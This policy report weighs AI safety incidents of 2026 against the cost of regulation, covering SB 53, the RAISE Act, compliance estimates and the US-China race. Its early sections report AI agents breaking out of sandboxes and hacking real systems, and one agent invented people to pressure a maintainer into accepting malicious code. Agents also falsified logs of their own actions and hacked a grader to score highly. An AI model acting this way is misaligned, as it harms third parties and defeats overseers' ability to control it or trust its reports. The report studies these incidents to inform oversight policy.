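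In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Scientific American reports that the institute called the open-source case its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that nobody had told to deceive. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

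AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut down the tests within about an hour. The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Mistakes in the set-up made the task look impossible in some runs, but they don't fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where agents had all they needed to solve the task properly.

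Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 should not be compared with AISI's one in 12. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across many kinds of tests, whereas AISI counted every unauthorised action, including failed attempts, in one exercise with open internet access.

Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during tests. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

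### What capability tests add

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* gave OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's first "Critical" rating for hacking ability. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company wrote the scale, ran the tests and decided the result, so the rating is best read as a serious warning from a company with an interest in the outcome. A high rating makes a model harder to sell freely, but it also advertises the model's power.

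The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In its June 2026 system card, a document on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

The best experiment on people without training points the other way, although it is older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent).

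Sceptics can fairly cite this trial against claims that a chatbot turns anyone into a virologist. But so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size can't rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI help nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The trial tested beginners, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about well-resourced groups.

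### Can developers contain their own models?

Supporters of binding rules rely heavily on developers' own statements and actions. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that developers may need to slow the growth of models' abilities until safeguards catch up. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September it paused training again after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of an updated Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

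More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for slower development. Amodei then published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and WYSO reported that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic support letting independent watchdogs assess how they develop their models. The other two proposals depend on other companies and governments, and the Hindustan Times points out that companies would probably need an antitrust waiver to agree on a pause. A company that slows down alone faces the same problem as the careful company in the earlier two-company example.

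These accounts come from interested parties. A slower pace may suit a company that is already ahead, and the employees who sign letters may not be typical of their colleagues. Still, OpenAI says its pause came at significant cost and delayed its research, which makes it more than a publicity exercise. Readers also don't have to trust OpenAI's motives to accept the central facts about the attack, because Hugging Face had found the break-in and published its own account first.

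Sceptics of new rules can fairly point out that the Hugging Face break-in did little measurable damage for an attack involving 700 agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded by working with OpenAI and calling for safety research in the open. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But small damage is weak evidence of control, because OpenAI did not decide where the damage stopped. The break-in ended partly because Hugging Face is a technology company with a good detection system, and a hospital might have been slower to notice.

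The models also ran under conditions that ordinary customers never encounter. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the company's usual safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If these results hold up, they are reassuring about the products on sale but less so about the laboratories, where developers switch off these safeguards to measure what a new model can do.

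Another argument, that the incidents came from badly configured tests, holds for most of what happened at Anthropic and some of what happened at AISI, but not for the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke through the barriers meant to contain them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better containment would not remove behaviour that training had reinforced, and OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score.

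The companies corrected themselves quickly once they knew. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access. But each correction followed an accident, and the September pause came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Sceptics could answer that the new controls may have caught the problem earlier this time, since OpenAI stopped the affected training run.

Finally, sceptics say that hacking is already illegal. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that the same break-in by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this. Victims might still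 sue for negligence, but only if they know what happened, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know until it told them.

### Why California received no report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

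*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended in September 2025, lists four kinds of incident under a narrow definition.

| What the developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | Nobody died or suffered an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below that level |
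| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but without death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Open to argument |

KQED and the Hindustan Times attribute the gap to the exemption for tests. The exemption is only part of the reason, because it appears only in the fourth category, and it may not fit the facts well. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to bring out hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI, and the agents' unauthorised messages had begun in May during ordinary training. Two weeks after Snow spoke, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The state might have been able to argue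 that the fourth category required a report, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

To answer opponents' concerns, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the committee's analysis. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law, SB 53, "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 strengthened. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have reported the attack to state officials in confidence, and the public might have learned nothing.

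### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Nobody outside the companies knows how often these incidents happen. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Complete logs would show whether agents still break out after a company adds monitoring and better isolation. A steep and lasting fall in incidents would support the view that developers can fix the problem themselves. If break-ins continued despite those measures, the case for outside supervision would be much stronger.

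Controlled experiments could separate bad configuration from bad behaviour. Researchers would give the same model the same task many times while changing one condition at a time, such as whether the task has a solution, whether the instructions forbid contact with real systems, or whether the usual safeguards are running. Anthropic's comparison of its three models can't separate the two, as the company acknowledges, because each model faced a different situation. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced it.

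The state investigations could establish what OpenAI's managers knew between May and July, which METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. If the warnings never reached anyone who could stop the tests, better internal procedures might be enough. If managers understood the warnings and continued the tests to save time, they would have been responding to the kind of commercial pressure that a common minimum standard is supposed to counter.

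The most useful evidence on biological risk would be a larger laboratory trial with current models. Researchers would need roughly 640 participants, about four times as many as in the first trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in a success rate of 6.6 per cent.

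## What safety rules cost innovation

Someone can accept that the incidents of 2026 were serious and still oppose a safety law because it might prevent more good than harm. Investors in start-ups make the best-known version of this argument. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out the politics of their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which makes its money by investing in start-ups. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to established Big Tech companies. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and argued that start-ups keep American technology ahead, which supports the country's economy and military.

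Free-market writers put more weight on the benefits people would miss out on. Reason credits AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with cutting the cost of early drug discovery by 30 to 70 per cent. Business groups complain most about the number of state laws. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it works out a national framework.

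### How a rule can slow a company down

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If reading a law, writing a safety plan and running the required tests costs $1 million, a company with $5 million in revenue spends 20 per cent of it on compliance, and a company with $5 billion spends 0.02 per cent. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that start-ups would have to take this money from product development, which would lead to a more concentrated market with fewer choices for customers.

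The delay caused by complying with a rule can be a greater burden than the expense of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives the example of the environmental impact statements that US agencies must prepare before major federal projects. A 2014 government report estimated that a statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million, which is modest for a large project. But the average statement took 1,675 days, or about four and a half years.

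A third problem is not knowing what the law requires. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart, an economist at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, criticised an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act because a model could pass an independent audit and still break the law if someone later judged its release unreasonably risky. Reason makes a similar complaint about the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would hold developers of "unreasonably dangerous" systems liable for harm even if they had taken care. It quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who believes that such a law would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold. That worry is fair for a liability law that covers developers of every size, but it doesn't apply to the frontier laws, because AlphaFold needed only a tiny fraction of the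 computing power at which they take effect.

Finally, states may make different rules. At a conference in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (a trade group for technology companies), pointed to online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they need to do so. He said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 45 states by March 2026, more than in all of 2025.

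The number of AI bills doesn't measure the cost of safety rules, because most bills never become law and most have nothing to do with frontier models. The frontier laws are fairly similar so far. New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The main difference is that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which California and New York do not, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

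### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA, Schruers's trade group. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, added two estimates to get this total.

The smaller figure, $39 billion, is the estimated saving from cheaper government contracts. The federal government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener used a survey finding that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive, and assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among contractors by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3 per cent, and 3 per cent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

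The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had projected that AI would raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Wagener used the Congressional Budget Office's ordinary forecast to represent the economy without preemption, then added Penn Wharton's entire AI gain to represent the economy with it. The gap between the two grows to $659 billion a year by 2035 and totals about $3.2 trillion over the decade. The government collects about 17.3 per cent of output in taxes, so its share of that gap is $561 billion.

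This calculation attributes to preemption everything that AI is expected to add to the economy. It would be right only if AI added nothing while state laws remained in force. It is also inconsistent with the first estimate, in which uniform rules raise AI use by 20 per cent. Applying that 20 per cent to the tax estimate would give about $112 billion, and a 2 per cent effect would give about $11 billion. These two figures are no better supported than Wagener's, because none of the three uses a measurement of how much state laws slow AI adoption.

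Wagener calls his figure conservative because he used Penn Wharton's projection, the lowest of the four he considered. That makes his estimate of how much AI will add cautious, but he also made the most generous possible assumption about how much of the gain depends on preemption.

An earlier version shows how easily the estimate changes. Wagener's May paper for CCIA, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), put the savings at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in taxes. By November he had lowered his estimate of the savings on contracts and nearly tripled the tax estimate, mainly because he used different economic projections. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and that no independent estimate supports it.

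Even a sound version of this estimate would be of little use in judging frontier safety rules. It covers state AI laws of every kind (the group counted 131 enacted in 2025) and leaves out the benefit of any harm those laws prevent.

### What happened under broader laws

Studies of how companies responded to regulation are more useful. The best-known ones on technology are about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

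Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They used the change in the United States to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 per cent, and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The comparison assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, which may not be true. It also covers only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

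Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The loss of new apps matters even if most apps fail, because nobody can tell in advance which few will become popular. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. They did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained.

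The third study examines a rule that, like the frontier laws, has a size threshold. French labour law imposes many extra duties on companies once they reach 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of companies producing patents drops just below that threshold. When export demand grew, companies just below the threshold increased their innovation less than others, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. They estimated that the regulations reduced innovation across the French economy by 5 to 6 per cent. The loss was in incremental improvements, and they found no similar fall in radical inventions.

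These studies are good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, but their estimates don't apply to laws on frontier AI models. GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student who sells one app. Many small apps earn so little that even a small new cost makes them not worth maintaining. When the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced AI models in 2024, it expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies.

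The same caution applies to a projection that Crenshaw cites on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, which says Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law concerned discrimination by AI systems and could apply to businesses that have never trained a model.

The French result is the most relevant, because an AI developer, like a French firm, could stay small to avoid a rule. Its incentive to do so would depend on the cost of exceeding the threshold. Aghion and his co-authors estimated that the French rules were equivalent to a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits. If frontier laws had a similar effect, developers would start training models with slightly less computing power than the legal threshold, and researchers could look for that pattern.

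Investors might also hold back because they expect today's narrow rules to become broader. The European venture study can't rule this out, because that expectation could reduce investment in companies that no current law covers.

### What frontier-safety laws cost the companies they cover

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, review it every year and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

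Several features keep the law's cost down. It doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models or require state approval before a release. Developers can include the required report in the system card they already publish. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million after opponents objected, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

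Estimates of what AI safety laws cost are scarce and mostly weak. The Commerce Department expected the federal reporting rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or 333 hours per company if it covered 15 companies. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that three business groups called this estimate far too low. The highest figure he found, up to $815,500 a year per company, came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments business.

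Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. He later used a similar method for the original RAISE bill. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that favours stricter rules, instead added up the salaries, outside tests and paperwork that a developer would need for each model under a draft of the EU's AI law.

| Rule | Source of the estimate | Cost to one developer |
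|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Commerce Department | 333 hours a year |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Three chatbots | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| New York's RAISE bill before its amendment | Several chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models | The Future Society | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |

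Rinehart's figures are a chatbot's guesses, and he calls all such estimates "heroic". But even his highest figure, 2,810 hours, would cost about $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the highest market rate he quotes for software engineers. That is only about 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Rinehart's estimates for broader laws are much larger, but at least one looks wrong. He puts the cost of ten years of California's privacy risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, using the state's own figures. Those figures are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or less than $0.8 billion in total. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) used chatbots to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over a decade. He thought the bill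 was broad enough to cover almost any computing in a business.

The Future Society had a political purpose too, as it published its estimate to argue for tougher rules during the final negotiations over the EU law. Its numbers also support part of the case for start-ups. The cost of compliance hardly rises with the size of the model, so it would take 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations but only 0.07 per cent for one trained with 10^26. For much smaller projects the share can be larger still. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU law could add as much as 17 per cent to the cost of developing some AI systems. These findings are compatible, and together they are a good reason to exempt small developers.

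The most important cost these estimates leave out is delay. The Future Society puts the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations at about €2 billion. If investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, each month that the finished model goes unused costs about €17 million, or 12 times the whole compliance bill. A rule that delayed releases by three months would therefore be expensive even if the paperwork were free. SB 53 does not delay releases, because developers may publish their reports on the day of release. A licensing law probably would, and Illinois's audits could if auditors were slow or hard to find. The estimates in hours also leave out what large developers in Illinois and New York must pay towards the state's oversight.

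Supporters of AI safety laws often say the laws burden companies little because most companies already do what they require. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said this about his bill. If he is right, the law also prevents little harm at first, since requiring a company to test its models adds no safety if it would have tested them anyway. The benefit would come later, if a company wanted to drop its safety plan to keep up with competitors and the law stopped it.

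AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the regulation debate, expect future systems to test models, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify officials. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule's start until AI could do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This could especially help small developers, although some costs would remain, such as the cost of redesigning an unsafe product.

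The idea works less well for the most serious risks. Models that can do all this work may already be dangerous, so the rule could take effect too late. The reports may also be hard to trust, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of the records of their own actions.

All these figures are forecasts. Ramaswamy and Perault, who also wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, accept that courts rarely have systematic data on the costs or benefits of state laws. They propose that governments review AI laws every six to twelve months and that companies be able to report their actual costs anonymously. Companies covered by SB 53 could already provide some of this information.

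### Will the thresholds catch smaller companies?

A law that does not apply to start-ups today may apply to them later, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Appenzeller and Perault recall that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Within two years, developers were giving away models of up to 670 billion parameters, and the proposal would have required approval for almost any useful model.

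By a rough calculation, many start-ups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations within ten years. An Nvidia H100, a common chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10^26 would take about 69 million hours of work by such chips, which would cost about $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. (The Future Society's figure of €2 billion is much higher because it includes buying the hardware and a year of salaries.) *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. If that continues, the same training run would cost about $35 million in five years and $9 million in ten.

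The critics would therefore be right to expect trouble under a law that used only a compute threshold. A threshold based on the cost of training has different problems. Developers often build on one another's models, so it can be hard to tell how much each one spent. The original RAISE Act covered some models trained to imitate a larger one if the computing cost more than $5 million. *New York's RAISE Act* (Burgher Gray, 2026) warned that this provision would apply to well-funded start-ups.

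Appenzeller and Perault preferred a threshold based on revenue, since a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. California did this four months later when it raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York then agreed to replace its cost thresholds with the same $500 million test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law also does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

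Cheaper computing will bring more companies under SB 53, but a start-up that passes 10^26 operations with less than $500 million in revenue has only the lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties would burden a company of 20 people, but much less than maintaining a full safety plan would.

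Inflation will also slowly lower the revenue threshold in real terms. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $390 million in today's money. Because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, a start-up could also face the full duties after a large company buys it.

California has no automatic way to correct any of this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust which companies the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, who presumably feared that the attorney general would extend the law to more companies. The attorney general could also have used it to exempt companies as computing got cheaper.

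Exemptions that protect small companies also reduce safety. A well-funded laboratory could train an extremely capable model and still have only the lighter duties because it has no revenue. A dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations might not be covered at all. Neither gap is evidence that the laws are too burdensome.

### A break-even calculation

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates for a real law.

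Suppose a rule costs each of ten developers $10 million a year, or $100 million in total, and its only benefit is to lower the chance of one kind of disaster. To break even, the rule must lower the disaster's yearly probability by $100 million divided by the loss the disaster would cause.

| Loss from the disaster | Reduction in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points |
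| $10 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

SB 53's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage. If the rule costs each developer $10 million a year, preventing a disaster of that size can't justify the cost unless the yearly chance of one is at least 10 per cent without the rule. Few people believe the chance is that high. To justify the rule, a supporter would need to expect either frequent disasters or much larger ones.

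At $100 billion, two people who agree on every detail of the rule and its cost could still disagree about whether to adopt it, because the answer depends on how likely the disaster is without the rule. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is 1 per cent needs the rule to prevent only one such disaster in ten. Someone who thinks it is 0.05 per cent should reject even a rule that worked perfectly, because it couldn't reduce the probability by more than 0.05 percentage points.

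If compliance cost each developer $1.1 million a year, as the highest of Rinehart's chatbot estimates for RAISE suggests, the necessary reductions in probability would be about a ninth of those in the table. The rule would have to lower the yearly probability of a $100 billion loss by only 0.011 percentage points.

The strongest case against safety rules therefore depends much more on lost innovation than on paperwork. Penn Wharton's projection implies that AI will add about $660 billion a year to US output by 2035. A rule that delayed or prevented 1 per cent of that gain would cost $6.6 billion a year. To break even, it would have to lower the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by 6.6 percentage points, which is hard to believe of any rule. Opponents have not shown that a reporting law would slow AI by 1 per cent, and they can't show it with the evidence from GDPR. But a long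 pause or a slow licensing system might easily slow AI by that much.

The calculation is least helpful for the largest losses. If the disaster is human extinction, a tiny reduction in probability can justify almost any cost, including the cost of stopping AI development. A critic can fairly object that this reasoning justifies too much, since nobody knows whether a given rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, one in a billion or not at all. It still makes sense to try the cheapest effective rules first, because they are worth having under the widest range of beliefs about the danger. A rule that cost each developer $1.1 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 90,000.

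## Competition with China and the rules other countries have made

Because American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, opponents of safety rules argue that the rules would slow only American companies and the United States would lose its lead. Speaker Johnson used this argument to reject a moratorium, warning that "we will lose our edge to China", according to WYSO. President Trump has applied it to regulation in general. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, he wrote that to win a race with adversaries, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". His former AI adviser David Sacks said that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that regards advanced AI as a grave risk, reports his remark in *China's AI runs on American chips*.

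The argument needs four premises:

- The American lead is small.
- Safety rules would use up a meaningful part of it.
- China would neither slow down nor accept similar limits.
- Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules reduce.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took that day's best open model and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. This test was lenient because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When they required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

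Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In practice the two comparisons are similar, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* reports much the same recent gap when it includes only Chinese open models.

Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, and the leading American companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis supports the first reason, with a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

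AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese developers seemed to be catching up.

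But GLM-5.2 had matched only models released by February. In April, two American models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that it couldn't tell from its results whether open models would make similar jumps. Later in July, it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

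Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a much smaller gap, found by Bloomberg Intelligence. Its analyst Robert Lea put the difference in benchmark scores at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure compares a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 with an Anthropic model's 83.4 on one test, LiveBench. A difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, and scores bunch together as models approach the maximum.

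This evidence reasonably supports an American lead of roughly six months, so the first premise is about right. But neither Epoch's estimate nor AISI's covers the models that companies keep for internal use, the supply of chips, or how widely businesses and armed forces use AI. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The Epoch and AISI estimates also measure the age of the American models that Chinese ones can now match, not how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down.

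### How much of the lead a rule would use up

Reporting duties should cause almost no delay. Those in SB 53 don't hold up a release. Even Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's original bill is 2,810 hours, or about seven weeks of work for ten people, who can do it while engineers are still training the model.

Audits could have a larger effect on the American lead over China. If an auditor needed a month to examine each finished model before the developer could release it, American models would come out a month later, and a six-month lead in released models would shrink to five. The lead wouldn't shrink by another month with each release, because the developer could train its next model during the audit.

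By contrast, a rule that slows development itself causes a loss that keeps growing. If China advances at the current American pace regardless of what American companies do, the time it takes to catch up equals the length of the American lead divided by the fraction by which the United States slows down.

| American pace under the rule | Time until a six-month lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent of the current pace | 10 years |
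| 90 per cent | 5 years |
| 50 per cent | 1 year |
| Complete pause | 6 months |

The bills before Congress would impose anything from almost no delay to a complete pause. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on reports and audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could delay work by months, but only in an emergency. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a new safety agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and a pause of that length would be twice as long as the US lead over China.

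Johnson's warning is therefore a reasonable objection to a moratorium, which is what he was talking about, but a weak objection to reports and audits. OpenAI's decisions to pause some training and shelve a release in 2026 have probably delayed it more than any American reporting law has.

The table may also exaggerate the danger of slowing down, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do these things. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have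 to wait for newer models to learn from.

ChinaTalk similarly argues that giving up some computing power slows progress less than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one. For example, if a company's training runs normally grow fourfold each year, halving their size sets the company back by only six months.

These estimates come from people who want to show that the United States could slow down without losing too much. An important limit of the estimates is that during a pause, Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they caught up. ChinaTalk accepts that the United States would lose part of its lead if it restricted its companies' computing power or methods, but says it would probably keep the rest.

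### Whether China would accept limits

Chinese leaders say they want AI to be safe. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI on the same day. However, Xi did not commit China to anything specific, and China, which is behind the United States in AI, has an obvious interest in limits that would hold the United States back.

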